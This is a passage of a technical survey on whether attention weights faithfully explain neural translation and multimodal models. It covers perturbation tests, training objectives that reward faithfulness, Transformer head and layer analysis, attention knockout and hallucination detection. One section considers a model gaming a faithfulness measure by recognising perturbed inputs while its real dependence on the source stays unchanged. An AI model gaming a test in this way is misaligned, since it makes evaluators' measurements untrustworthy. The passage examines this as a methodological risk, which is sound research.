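A further experiment used attention weights to guide a simple network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an imitation model. The original weights therefore contain useful information about which words matter for the task. This doesn't show that the original model relied on those words for a particular prediction, because the experiment measures how useful the weights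 are to a different network.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's remaining objection is that attention may provide *an* explanation, even if it isn't the only one. For example, two different sentences in a review might each be enough to show that it is negative. They accept, however, that very different weights with the same output are a problem for anyone who wants a single faithful account of how the model reached its prediction.

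Moradi and colleagues replied in 2021 that the first objection doesn't apply to translation, where attention is very useful. The results of Vashishth and colleagues support this reply. Training and testing with equal attention weights reduced the original score by an average of 51.2% in translation and 49.5% in tasks with two input texts. The loss was far smaller for classification of single texts. Vashishth and colleagues put it at 0.1%, though the accuracies they report give about 0.6%.

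The result for paired texts needs some caution because, in the simpler of the two models for these tasks, the classifier receives only a weighted average of the states from one text. The second text, such as a question, can influence the answer only through the attention weights, so equal weights remove its influence completely. Accuracy on sentence pairs fell to 33.9%, about the level of random guessing among three answers. In translation, the decoder still receives the target prefix and an average of the source, so the loss is better evidence that selecting source positions matters.

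The reply is less convincing on the second objection. Moradi and colleagues describe the imitation models as less accurate than models with ordinary attention, but Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the two had similar F1 scores. It was the simple network that performed worse with the imitation models' weights. Moradi and colleagues also changed the weights separately at each output step and didn't train a translation model to produce the alternative heatmaps.

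The evidence needed depends on the claim. Someone who says that two contradictory heatmaps are equally good explanations should show that a trained model could produce both. The claim that "century" didn't depend on the weight of "sto" at one step is narrower, and testing it requires intervening only in the existing model. The main worry is then whether the intervention was strong enough and whether the decoder could respond to it normally.

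Attention can be useful in translation as a whole without being necessary for every word. It could be essential for a numeral and almost irrelevant for "of" after "fond". When the model still predicts "of" under a strong perturbation, attention wasn't necessary for that word, so both sides of the dispute have reason not to read much into its heatmap.

### From a result to the next control

| Observation | Possible causes | Next control |
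|---|---|---|
| A word survives ZeroOutMax | The prefix is enough; other states hold the same information; the context vector barely moved | Calculate d_t, then remove the position with the largest gradient or several positions together |
| A word survives Uniform | The model needs only a rough representation of the source; attention was already nearly equal | Check the entropy of the weights, then borrow context vectors from unrelated sentences |
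| A word survives ZeroOut | The prefix is enough; the word is the decoder's default output for a zero vector | Count how many other words turn into the same word |
| A full stop or end-of-sentence marker survives LastEncoderState | The model was already attending to the last position; the last state makes it end the sentence | Calculate d_t and count full stops that appear in the middle of sentences |
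| A word changes when the top position goes, but not when a random one does | The word depended on the top position; removing that position moved the context vector further | Remove lower-ranked positions together until the vector moves equally far |
| A word changes whichever position goes | The prediction was close to a tie; the model needs several positions together | Check the word's original lead over the runner-up, then use OnlyMax to see whether the top state is enough |
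| A word changes under RandomPermute only | The shuffle supplied evidence for another source word | Run a fixed number of shuffles and report the share that preserve the word |
| A word changes under every test | The model lost source information it needed; the decoder responded arbitrarily to unfamiliar vectors | Try other replacement values and models trained from different random starting points |

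## Training a model to pass the tests

Moradi and colleagues also used the three perturbations in training. They wanted a translation model whose output changes when its attention changes, so that its heatmaps would be more trustworthy.

### The training objective

Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour. The faithfulness score F(M) can't be part of the loss because it counts changed words, and a tiny adjustment to the parameters usually changes no words, so the count gives no direction for improvement. Moradi and colleagues instead used the probability of a word, which changes smoothly as the parameters change.

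The ordinary translation loss for one word is −log p(y | c_t), where y is the correct word and c_t the normal context vector. To this they add

0.5 log p(ŷ | c_zom) + 0.375 log p(ŷ | c_uni) + 0.125 log p(ŷ | c_perm)

Here ŷ is the word the model predicts with normal attention, and the three vectors are the context vectors under ZeroOutMax, Uniform and RandomPermute. Minimising the sum raises the probability of the correct word under normal attention and lowers the probability of ŷ under perturbed attention.

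Suppose the model gives the correct word, "century", a probability of 0.9 without perturbation, 0.6 under ZeroOutMax, 0.3 under Uniform and 0.1 under RandomPermute. The translation loss is 0.11 and the added term is −0.99. Halving the probability under ZeroOutMax lowers the total by another 0.35, as much as raising the probability without perturbation from 0.64 to 0.9.

With a single test at full weight and a correct prediction, the two parts combine into one ratio:

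−log p(y | c_t) + log p(y | c′_t) = −log [p(y | c_t) / p(y | c′_t)]

This trains the model to make the word much more probable with its normal context vector than with the perturbed one. The formula does not specify which word should replace it.

### Starting point and clipping

In their first attempts at training with this objective, Moradi and colleagues found that a model had trouble learning the constraint before it could give correct translations a reasonable probability. They therefore trained each model in the ordinary way first and then switched to the new objective.

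This probably helps because an untrained decoder has not learned to use the source, so it gives a word nearly the same probability whatever the attention weights are. The ratio is then close to 1 and its logarithm close to 0. When the model happens to predict the correct word, the two parts of the loss cancel, and the model learns almost nothing from that word.

The other difficulty is that the added term has no lower limit. The translation loss can't fall below 0, but the logarithm of a probability keeps falling as the probability approaches 0. Training could therefore keep lowering the total by pushing a perturbed probability from 0.001 to 0.0001, which changes no output words, instead of improving the translations. Moradi and colleagues clipped the faithfulness loss at 2.5 for each output word, presumably referring to its magnitude, since the term is never positive. For a single test,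 that corresponds to a probability of about 8%. Lowering the probability further doesn't reduce the loss, and by then another word is usually more probable anyway.

The paper doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each test or to the weighted sum. If it applies to the sum, a probability of 0.13% under Uniform would reach the limit by itself, and training would no longer push the model to change the word under ZeroOutMax. Anyone reproducing the method would do better to clip each test's term separately.

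### Scores and translation quality

The score on all three tests together rose for both languages, and far more for function words than for content words.

| Words that change under all three tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| German-English, content words | 76% | 89% |
| German-English, function words | 32% | 86% |
| Czech-English, content words | 78% | 89% |
| Czech-English, function words | 33% | 82% |

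These scores come from selected checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training). Moradi and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest faithfulness among those within 0.5 BLEU of the best on validation data, so the scores show what is attainable with little loss in quality.

The gains by part of speech follow the same pattern. In German-English, particles rose from 0.13 to 0.63 and punctuation from 0.19 to 0.70, while numbers rose only from 0.84 to 0.86. However, particles, punctuation, adpositions, determiners and pronouns all end up below 0.80, which doesn't fit the overall result of 86% for function words.

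To measure translation quality, Moradi and colleagues trained three models with each objective and gave the ordinary models extra training steps, so that longer training could not explain a difference. Average BLEU rose from 24.85 to 25.21 for German and from 19.68 to 20.4 for Czech. The gains are statistically significant (p < 0.01) in a test that resamples sentences, but the researchers don't report how much the three runs differed.

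They offer two explanations for the better translations. The objective may stop the model from relying too much on the target prefix, or it may force the model to learn translations that the source justifies. Their examples fit either explanation. For "es ist alles hier" ("it is all here"), the ordinary model produced the stock phrase "it's all right", and the retrained one produced "it's all here". For "im Norden" ("in the north"), the ordinary model produced "from north america", and the retrained one produced "from north". Perturbing the attention did not change the ordinary model's output in these cases.

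Some preserved words may not be faults that training should remove. A model that no longer writes "of" after "she is fond" when its attention moves has not become better at English. Moradi and colleagues acknowledge that function words could be left out of the objective, but they kept them in because attention might help with those that depend on distant parts of the sentence.

### Sharper attention does not help

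More concentrated attention might make a model depend more on the source word it attends to. Moradi and colleagues tested this by replacing the faithfulness term with a penalty on the entropy of the attention weights.

| | Normalised entropy, German | Normalised entropy, Czech | Content-word score, German | Content-word score, Czech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.29 | 0.23 | 76% | 78% |
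| Entropy penalty | 0.14 | 0.11 | 76% | 73% |
| Faithfulness objective | 0.32 | 0.27 | 89% | 89% |

The penalty halved the attention entropy but did not raise the score, which fell for Czech content words. Function words scored 33% in both languages, about the same as with ordinary training. The faithfulness objective raised the score but made attention slightly less concentrated.

The drop in Czech is surprising because, other things being equal, removing the top position disturbs the context vector more when that position has more weight. A likely explanation is that several source states contain the same information. The penalty makes the model concentrate its attention on one of them, but the others can still replace it if it is removed. A heatmap with one bright cell per word is therefore not evidence that the word depended on that source position.

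### Dependence on the source or recognition of the test

Moradi and colleagues conclude that training made the decoder depend more on attention. But a decoder could also raise its score by learning to recognize perturbed context vectors and output a different word when it receives one. With unperturbed context, it could still predict "of" from the prefix alone, and the heatmap would be no more informative than before.

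Related measures are known to be open to this kind of manipulation. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) examined comprehensiveness, which tests whether a prediction weakens when the words in an explanation are removed, and sufficiency, which tests whether it stays about the same when only those words remain. They greatly raised a model's scores on both without changing its predictions or explanations on normal inputs. Their method exploits the difference between normal texts and texts with words missing.

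The best available evidence on the translation models comes from training on one test and measuring the others. These are the scores for function words in Czech-English:

| Trained on | ZeroOutMax | Uniform | RandomPermute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 48% | 64% |
| ZeroOutMax | 84% | 87% | 95% |
| Uniform | 56% | 98% | 91% |
| RandomPermute | 74% | 97% | 98% |

Training on RandomPermute raised the Uniform score from 48% to 97%, even though the training included no equal weights. Moradi and colleagues take such transfer as a sign that the decoder depends more on attention in general. A decoder that had only learned to recognise shuffled attention might not react to an average of all the source states.

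Training on Uniform looks much worse. It raised the Uniform score to 98% but the ZeroOutMax score only from 46% to 56%. For German content words, ZeroOutMax stayed at 81% and RandomPermute fell from 93% to 91%, so there was no transfer to either test. Uniform supplies the same context vector at every step of a sentence, which may make it especially easy to recognise. A more charitable explanation is that ZeroOutMax leaves intact neighbouring states that hold related information, and the model can legitimately produce the same words from those. Still, a general increase in dependence on the source should have raised scores more widely.

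The transfer that did occur isn't decisive either. All three tests usually take weight away from the top state and give the decoder a context vector that doesn't match its own state, and a decoder could learn to detect that mismatch. If the experimenters used the unrescaled version of ZeroOutMax, the context vector would also be unusually short, which is an even simpler clue.

The BLEU gains and the "all here" example are evidence of real dependence, because they come from output under normal attention, where there is no perturbation to recognise. But almost any helpful regularisation could produce a gain of half a point, and the researchers chose the few examples. Dependence seems likely to have increased, but probably by much less than the jump from 32% to 86% suggests.

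A better test would disturb the context vector while keeping the information needed to predict the word. Two of the 2019 diagnostic variants, OnlyMax and KeepMaxUniformOthers, nearly do this because they keep the most-attended state. Under OnlyMax, a retrained model that depends on that state should keep about as many content words as the ordinary model (83%), while one that reacts to anything unusual should keep far fewer. Moradi and colleagues don't report results on these variants for the retrained models.

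The opposite control removes the needed information but leaves the context vector looking normal. For example, the experimenter could replace "sto" ("hundred") with "tisíc" ("thousand") in the Czech sentence about Moore's law, encode the new sentence, and use its context vector at the step that produced "century", keeping the decoder state and target prefix unchanged. A decoder that uses the source should now move towards "millennium" or "thousand". If the retrained model did so more often than the ordinary one, recognising the test would be a very unlikely explanation.

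### Later methods

Researchers have since applied nearly the same idea to models that answer questions about images, where the image is the source. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors by such a model and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image. During reinforcement learning, they hid part of each image, typically 60%, and rewarded the model according to how much its output distributions with the full and masked images diverged. This again favours a high ratio of an answer's probability with the source to its probability without it.

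The missing lower limit could make training collapse. When the added reward had a weight of 0.02, a model with 3 billion parameters improved its average accuracy from 47.9% to 49.9%. At 0.04, its training collapsed and accuracy fell to 34.4%. A larger model that collapsed inserted entirely unrelated words into its reasoning. Wang and colleagues prevented most collapses by penalizing the entropy of both output distributions, whereas Moradi and colleagues had clipped the loss. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) raises the same objection for text, that a model can increase the divergence without limit and so collect reward without reasoning better. It proposes a bounded substitute.

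Collapse came sooner when Wang and colleagues blacked out the whole image. They suggest that doing so teaches the model to attend to an image regardless of what it shows, a concern similar to the one about the translation models.

Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *CPPO*, deal with that worry by adding a harmless disturbance. For each image they make one copy with most of the content masked or cropped away and another with, say, slightly different colours. Let D⁻ be the divergence of the output distribution when information is missing and D⁺ the divergence under the harmless change. With τ as a constant that sets the scale, their loss can be written as

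log(1 + exp((D⁺ − D⁻) / τ))

With τ = 1, a model with D⁻ = 3 and D⁺ = 0.1 has a loss of 0.05. A model that reacts equally to both copies, with D⁻ = D⁺ = 3, has a loss of 0.69, the same as one that reacts to neither. The method of Wang and colleagues would reward the first two models equally. The loss also can't fall below 0, so making the divergence ever larger gains little.

Rezaei and colleagues first tested their perturbations on a model that had not been trained for the task. The harmless ones lowered average accuracy from 42.1% to between 40.7% and 41.4%, and the destructive ones lowered it to about 27%. The researchers also applied the loss only in answers that beat their group's average, and only to the half of the words whose uncertainty rose most when the image was masked. In a smaller experiment, this gave 38.6% accuracy, compared with 36.2% when they included every word. This result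 gives some support for leaving words such as "of" out of the translation objective.

When trained on the same data, the smaller model averaged 40.0% with their method and 38.1% with the method of Wang and colleagues, while the larger model averaged 48.2% and 46.8%. Reinforcement learning without either addition gave 37.8% and 46.7%, so rewarding divergence alone raised the averages on these benchmarks by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced the higher-scoring method, but it suggests that the harmless copy and the selection of words matter.

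For language models that answer from documents, *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes a more direct approach. A small classifier marks statements in the document that conflict with what the model learned earlier, and an added loss raises the attention on those statements. The entropy experiment suggests that more attention on a statement doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on it, but the evaluation tests for this dependence by altering the documents and checking whether the answer matches the altered fact. One model's exact matches on single-step questions rose from 49.0% to 91.7%. The system also filters out irrelevant statements and tags the conflicting ones, so the gain can't be attributed to the loss alone.

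## Adapting the tests to Transformers

The tests so far replace one context vector per output step, but a Transformer has many. Its decoder is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several *attention heads*, each with its own attention weights over the source. The German-English model that Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) analysed in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* had six decoder layers with four heads each, so it computed 24 sets of weights for every output token. Moradi and colleagues tested only recurrent models, so anyone running ZeroOutMax on a Transformer first has to decide which weights to change.

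### Value vectors and the residual connection

In head k of a layer, learned matrices turn the decoder state s_t into a *query*, and each source state h_i into a *key* and a *value vector* v_i^k. The head compares the query with the keys, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The context vector is then a weighted sum of value vectors instead of source states:

c_t^k = Σ_i α_ti^k v_i^k

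The layer multiplies each head's context vector by an output matrix W^k, adds up the results, and adds that sum to the decoder state it started from:

a_t = Σ_k c_t^k W^k

s′_t = s_t + a_t

The second addition is a *residual connection*, which carries s_t past the cross-attention unchanged. If a_t is small in norm compared with s_t, the layer passes on mostly s_t, which contains information from the target prefix.

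Source information can also reach the prediction by other routes. The decoder state goes through cross-attention again in the next layer. Within each layer, self-attention draws on the states of earlier output words, which contain source information. Perturbing one layer at one step therefore leaves much of the source available.

### No single most attended position

Averaging attention weights across heads can give the highest weight to a source word that no single head weights most. Suppose one head assigns weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to three source words, and another assigns 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The averages are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so the second word has the highest average weight, although neither head weights it most.

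The top position also depends on the layer. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found that early layers tend to attend to the source word matching the last output word, and later layers to the source word matching the next one. When their model had written "a" and was about to write "student", early layers attended to "ein" and later layers to "Schüler". Removing the top position from an early layer may therefore remove the source of the previous output word.

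Later layers also recompute their attention, so if the experimenter removes "Schüler" in layer 4 only, the heads in layer 5 can still attend to it, perhaps more than before.

### Attention on tokens that contribute almost nothing

In Transformers, the source position with the most attention weight is often a punctuation mark or special token rather than a word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained a model on 1.9 million sentence pairs and compared its attention with manual alignments of 508 pairs. In the layer that matched the alignments best, 60.6% of the errors were output tokens aligned with the source's final punctuation mark or end-of-sentence token.

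To find out what role these tokens played, the researchers measured how much each prediction depended on the source and on the target prefix. They added slight random noise to the input vectors of one, left the other unchanged, and recorded how much the probability of the output word varied. In a sentence beginning "ladies and gentlemen", the word "gentlemen" depended largely on the prefix, especially "ladies". The word "by" also depended mainly on the prefix, where "begin" had the most influence. But the first piece of the name "Burtone" depended almost entirely on the source. The words that depended heavily on the prefix were also the ones with large attention weights on the final tokens.

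A possible explanation is that the end-of-sentence token's value vector had a length close to zero in every head. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it can't ignore every token, but it can put its weight on one that adds almost nothing. The residual connection then supplies nearly all of the layer's output, so attention to the end token reduces the source's contribution, much as a gate would.

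The token with this role isn't always the same. In one of five models trained from different random starting points, the final punctuation mark had the near-zero vector instead.

The researchers also calculated how often each part of speech gave more than half its attention to the final tokens:

| Part of speech | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Adpositions | 49.1% |
| Particles | 33.9% |
| Nouns | 24.0% |
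| Adjectives | 13.1% |
| Verbs | 12.4% |
| Determiners | 9.4% |
| Numbers | 6.8% |
| Auxiliaries | 4.5% |

The results for adpositions, particles and numbers match what the recurrent experiments would suggest, but those for auxiliaries and determiners don't. In the recurrent experiments, "is" and "the" were among the function words that most often stayed the same, yet here auxiliaries and determiners seldom put most of their attention on the final tokens. Differences between the models may explain this, but a model can also attend to real source words without its prediction depending on them. A low weight on the end token is therefore not evidence that a prediction depends on the source.

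Ferrando and Costa-jussà show that high attention weight on the end token, attention outputs with small norms, and dependence on the prefix occur together. This is good but indirect evidence for the gating explanation, since they didn't move attention off the end token and check whether the model's output changed.

The pattern seems to extend to larger models. In *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Mutisya and Mugane (2026) measured cross-attention in a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's model for 200 languages. When it translated 1,000 English sentences into each of four African languages, ordinary words received only 9% to 17% of the weight, and the end token received most of the rest. Elsewhere, the paper gives the share of ordinary words as 30% to 35%, so these figures need some caution. The researchers didn't measure value vectors or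 perturb the model.

### What ZeroOutMax does to such a token

In an invented example, a single head is about to contribute to "gentlemen". The German source has "liebe Kolleginnen und Kollegen" ("dear colleagues"), which favours "colleagues", while the prefix "ladies and" favours "gentlemen". Each vector has two entries, the first scoring "colleagues" and the second "gentlemen". Three source words contribute (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the end token contributes (0, 0). The residual connection adds (0.5, 0.6).

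| Test | Weights (end token, then words) | Attention output | With the residual | Output word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8, 0.1, 0.06, 0.04 | (0.14, 0.10) | (0.64, 0.70) | gentlemen |
| ZeroOutMax, not rescaled | 0, 0.1, 0.06, 0.04 | (0.14, 0.10) | (0.64, 0.70) | gentlemen |
| ZeroOutMax, rescaled | 0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | (0.70, 0.50) | (1.20, 1.10) | colleagues |
| Uniform | 0.25 each | (0.50, 0.50) | (1.00, 1.10) | gentlemen |
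| All weight on the end token | 1, 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.60) | gentlemen |

Without rescaling, ZeroOutMax removes 80% of the attention and changes nothing. A real end token's vector is only close to zero, so the test would change almost nothing, and the word would count as preserved only for that reason.

Rescaling multiplies the weight of every source word by 1 / (1 − 0.8), or five. The source now outweighs the prefix, and the output changes. A standard faithfulness score would count "gentlemen" as dependent on the most attended position, even though rescaling added source information to a step that had used very little. Rescaling was the better choice for recurrent models, but here the test measures how much source information the model receives instead of which source words matter. Uniform has the same problem, since it raises the combined weight of the source words from 0.2 to 0.75.

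The perturbation in the last row, which gives all the attention weight to a near-zero token, is a useful replacement for ZeroOut. Unlike the recurrent decoders, a Transformer that regularly attends to such a token has often produced nearly empty attention outputs, so this is a more natural way to shut out the source. It may still be unusual for all heads and layers to do this at once.

### Ranking by vector length or excluding end tokens

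Kobayashi and colleagues propose ranking positions by the length of what they add to the output, instead of by weight. For one head, that is the weight times the length of the value vector after the output matrix. For a whole layer, they add up the vectors that all heads contribute from position i and take the length of the sum:

‖ Σ_k α_ti^k v_i^k W^k ‖

This gives one ranking per layer and lets opposing contributions from different heads cancel. In the example, the end token scores 0 and the first source word ranks highest.

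The alternative is to leave out the final tokens. Both methods improve agreement with manual alignments, measured by alignment error rate (lower is better). The figures are for the best layer, averaged over five training runs.

| Ranking method | Matching the word about to come | Matching the word just produced |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Vector length | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Attention weight without final tokens | 39.3 | 23.5 |

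Exclusion gave slightly lower alignment error and is simpler. It also shows that heads with most of their weight on a final token often still rank the relevant source word next. But the experimenter has to know which tokens to exclude, and a full stop or question mark may carry information in one model and none in another. Ranking by vector length adapts to this automatically. Small differences in alignment error don't establish which ranking better predicts the effect of a perturbation.

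Like the distance d_t, vector length doesn't show whether changing the vector would change the output word. It is also an unreliable way to choose a layer. The layer with the greatest average length worked well for the word just produced, with an error rate of 25.0, but very poorly for the word about to be produced, with an error rate of 83.0. ALTI+ measures contributions through the whole network, so it doesn't require choosing a layer.

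It is sensible to combine the two methods by using vector lengths to identify tokens whose vectors are near zero, holding those tokens' weights fixed, and perturbing only the remaining positions. If the experimenter removes the first source word in the example, its weight of 0.1 should go to the other two words in proportion to their existing weights. The end token then stays at 0.8, the other two words get 0.12 and 0.08, and the total weight on real source words remains 0.2. Ordinary rescaling would instead move 89% of the removed weight to the end token.

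### One head, one layer or all of them

Perturbing one head is the most precise intervention, but it will usually leave the output unchanged because other heads can carry the same information. Suppose two heads each add 0.4 to the score of "colleagues", and the prefix gives another word a lead of 0.3. The model still outputs "colleagues" if either head is removed, but switches to the other word if both are. An experimenter who tested the heads separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

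Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from a Transformer translation model step by step. Translation quality collapsed only after they had removed more than 60% of the cross-attention heads. Self-attention was even more redundant, with BLEU staying around 30 when only 20% of the encoder's or decoder's self-attention heads remained. In such a model, one can conclude very little when a single-head test leaves a word unchanged.

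Perturbing all heads in all layers avoids the problem and comes closest to testing the original question of whether the word needed this source position at this step. Some evidence from speech models also favours looking at heads and layers together. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) compared cross-attention with a separate estimate of which parts of the input mattered. Combining heads and layers improved the agreement, but attention still captured only about half of the input's estimated relevance. However, a joint perturbation disturbs the model more and can't show which heads or layers produce the effect.

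Testing layers one at a time, and then heads, can locate where a Transformer uses its source context, but a changed output may have another cause because some heads do other jobs. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that language models use to translate. To find heads concerned with meaning, they gave the model example translations that were unrelated to their source sentences, then restored one head's normal output at a time to see which brought back the correct prediction. To find heads concerned with the target language, they used examples in the wrong languages. The two groups of heads barely overlapped.

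They then set the outputs of the chosen heads to zero in Google's Gemma-3-12B and tested translation between English and ten other languages, in both directions. Removing as few as 1% of the heads substantially reduced translation quality, while removing random heads did much less harm. Removing the language heads did the most damage to translation out of English, and the model began to mix several languages in one sentence. For translation into English, removing the meaning heads did the most damage, and the output was still English but a poor translation.

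If an output word changes from English to French after such an intervention, the model may have lost the language instruction rather than the source. A head with a tidy heatmap may also do something other than drive the translation. *Token Alignment Heads* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) identifies heads that map source tokens to target tokens, but Lasnier and colleagues' method did not pick out those heads in the model checked.

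### When source and output share one sequence

Most current language models have only a decoder. The instruction, source and output form one sequence, and self-attention lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The source therefore has no separate set of attention weights that adds up to 1. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026), which describes a simultaneous translation system, reports a small check on 78 texts in which about 17% of the attention from the model's drafted words went to the source and 81% went to other parts of the prompt.

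The highest weight in the whole sequence is therefore a poor target for ZeroOutMax. It may well fall on the first token, which in many language models absorbs attention much as the end token does in translation models. The usual test instead blocks attention from chosen output positions to the whole source. Researchers call this an *attention knockout*. In the selected layers, they add a term to the attention score between position i and an earlier position j:

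M_ij = −∞ if i is a blocked output position and j is in the source, otherwise 0

The softmax then gives the source a weight of exactly 0 and rescales the rest. If the source had 17% of the weight, the other positions' weights grow by a factor of 1 / 0.83, or about 1.2, which is much less than the fivefold increase in the earlier example. The source may have far more weight in another head, so the experimenter should record its share.

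To test one word, the experimenter supplies the original output up to that word and blocks attention to the source from the position holding the previous token, where the model computes its next prediction. The source tokens should stay in the sequence, because deleting them would shift the positions of all later tokens. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), a study of audio models, kept the original position numbers for this reason. Blocking other connections in the same layers is a helpful control, which *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) used with windows of four layers.

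### Leaks through intermediate positions

Blocking one position's attention to the source doesn't stop source information from reaching it through other positions. In a prompt with a document, a question and then an answer, the question's tokens can attend to the document, and the answer can then get information about the document by attending to the question. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes this effect in models that answer questions about images, where even punctuation between the question and the answer can pass information along. The test then measures only what the direct connection adds to the information that arrives indirectly.

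The experimenter can stop the leak by blocking attention to the source from every position after it. *Back to the Question* (2026) compared a narrow block, on only the last position of the prompt, with a wide block, on all the text after the images. If the wide block covers every layer, no source information can reach the output, which is much the same as running the model without the source. If it starts at a middle layer, the later positions keep whatever they took from the source in earlier layers.

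Song, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Source Is Not Enough*, measured how much can remain. They gave two speech models, MOSS-Audio and MiMo-Audio, several recordings and a question about one of them. Sometimes a model answered with a fact from the wrong recording, such as the colour of a backpack when the question was about a suitcase. The researchers left the first 18 of 36 layers unchanged and, in the other 18, blocked all later positions from attending to the irrelevant recording. The table shows the number of these wrong answers in 2,048 test conditions per model.

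| Condition | MOSS, open answer | MiMo, open answer | MOSS, multiple choice | MiMo, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 151 | 22 | 175 | 94 |
| Late layers blocked | 2 | 3 | 124 | 49 |
| Late layers blocked, intermediate states replaced | – | – | 6 | 1 |

Blocking removed nearly all the errors when the models had to produce an answer themselves, but more than half remained with multiple choice. The researchers suspected that the states of the question and answer options already contained the wrong fact, so they replaced those states with ones from a run in which the question and options had no early access to the irrelevant recording. This removed almost all the errors. Putting the original states into that run brought back 125 and 49 errors.

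The block was stricter in the open-answer test because it stopped generated tokens from attending to the irrelevant recording in any layer. This probably doesn't explain the difference, because the extra restriction could hardly matter in a version with one-token answers about colours, and there blocking still removed all 32 of MOSS's open-answer errors but only 14 of its 51 multiple-choice errors.

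The size of the leak varies between tasks. *AudioLens* (2025) blocked audio only at the last token, and accuracy still usually fell notably, so the earlier text positions hadn't gathered enough information to replace the audio.

### Blocking experiments on translation and audiovisual models

Whereas Song and colleagues blocked a source that the model should have ignored, Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) blocked input that the model needed in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*. They tested four older language models on translation between English and French, using a prompt with five examples. From a chosen layer onwards, they blocked either the examples or the entire input, including the sentence to translate.

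The two 7-billion-parameter Llama models no longer needed the examples after about layer 18 of 32 when translating into French, or about layer 14 when translating into English. Blocking the entire input was much more harmful. For Llama and GPT-Neo, translation into French never matched normal performance, however late the block began. The models had apparently identified the task by the middle layers but still needed the source to produce the translation. However, if the block also covered the first token, that could have caused part of the damage.

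The same models show redundancy between layers. When Sia and colleagues switched off attention in one layer at a time, Llama performed almost normally if the layer was at about layer 20 or later. Blocking the input throughout the late layers does harm the translation, so a single-layer test would understate how much late attention matters.

A model can also replace a blocked source with another source. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes in video and sound, to describe 500 clips, half of which had their soundtrack swapped for an unrelated one. Blocking attention from the generated words to the audio didn't make descriptions of the sound worse in the normal clips, because the model could infer the sounds from the picture. In the mismatched clips, blocking attention to the video in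 the deeper layers improved descriptions of the sound. If a dog is visible, a correct description of its barking is therefore weak evidence that the model used the soundtrack.

### A recommended order

For a multi-head model, it makes sense to begin with the broadest test and then narrow it down.

1. Run the model normally and store the weights and value vectors for every head and layer. Identify tokens with near-zero vectors, and check them again for each newly trained model.
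2. Shut out the whole source at one output step, in all heads and layers. In an encoder-decoder model, put all the cross-attention weight on a near-zero token. In a decoder-only model, block the source from the predicting position. If the word survives, block all positions after the source as well, to find out whether relays or earlier output words supplied the information.
3. For words that change, remove one source position at a time from all heads and layers. Start with the position that contributes the longest vector in the later layers, and compare it with the others. Keep the weights of near-zero tokens fixed.
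4. Apply Uniform and a fixed number of shuffles to the remaining source positions, without changing their combined weight. In a decoder-only model, restrict both tests to the source span.
5. Repeat the tests that changed the word in windows of several layers, then in groups of heads, and only then in single heads. Use random heads or other connections in the same layers as controls.

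## Detecting output that the source does not support

People who rely on a translation or summary mainly want to know whether it is right. Whether a word depends on the source is a separate question from whether the source supports it, so a preserved word is not necessarily one that the model made up.

### Dependence and support

| | The source supports the word | The source does not support the word |
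|---|---|---|
| **Preserved** | "century" for "sto let" ("hundred years") | "right" in "it's all right", for "es ist alles hier" ("it is all here") |
| **Changed** | A correctly translated number | "bank" for "Bank", in a sentence about a bench |

The source probably supports most preserved words. The German-English model of Moradi and colleagues preserved about 54% of its output words under at least one test. The majority were function words, and most of them must have been correct, or the translations would have been unreadable. If 5% of all the output words were unsupported and the tests preserved every one of them, only about 9% of the preserved words would be unsupported. Flagging every preserved word as unsupported would then be wrong about nine times in ten.

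The tests also miss the errors in the bottom right cell. For example, when the speech models of Song and colleagues gave an open answer with a fact from the wrong recording, the answer nearly always depended on that recording.

Low dependence on the source could still be a useful warning sign for a whole sentence. If a model ignores its source throughout, the output can match the source only by luck. Most researchers who have looked for hallucinations in this way have therefore scored whole translations.

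### Measuring the source's contribution

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, divided the credit for each predicted word between the source and the target prefix. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score of the predicted word and works backwards through the network. At each neuron, it divides the credit among the inputs in proportion to what they added. In their version, only positive inputs count. If three inputs add 3, 1 and −2, they receive three quarters, one quarter and nothing. No credit gets lost on the way, so at every output step t

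R_t(source) + R_t(prefix) = 1

In their English-French Transformer, the source's share fell as the translation grew longer and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence marker. This fits Moradi and colleagues' finding that perturbation almost never changes the marker.

To imitate a hallucinating model, Voita and colleagues replaced the prefix with the start of an unrelated sentence. The source's share then dropped sharply at every position, even when the unrelated prefix was only one token long. The drop was smaller in a model that had learned from its own translations as well as human ones, training that earlier research had found to reduce hallucinations. But the researchers supplied the wrong prefixes themselves and did not check whether the source supported the words that followed.

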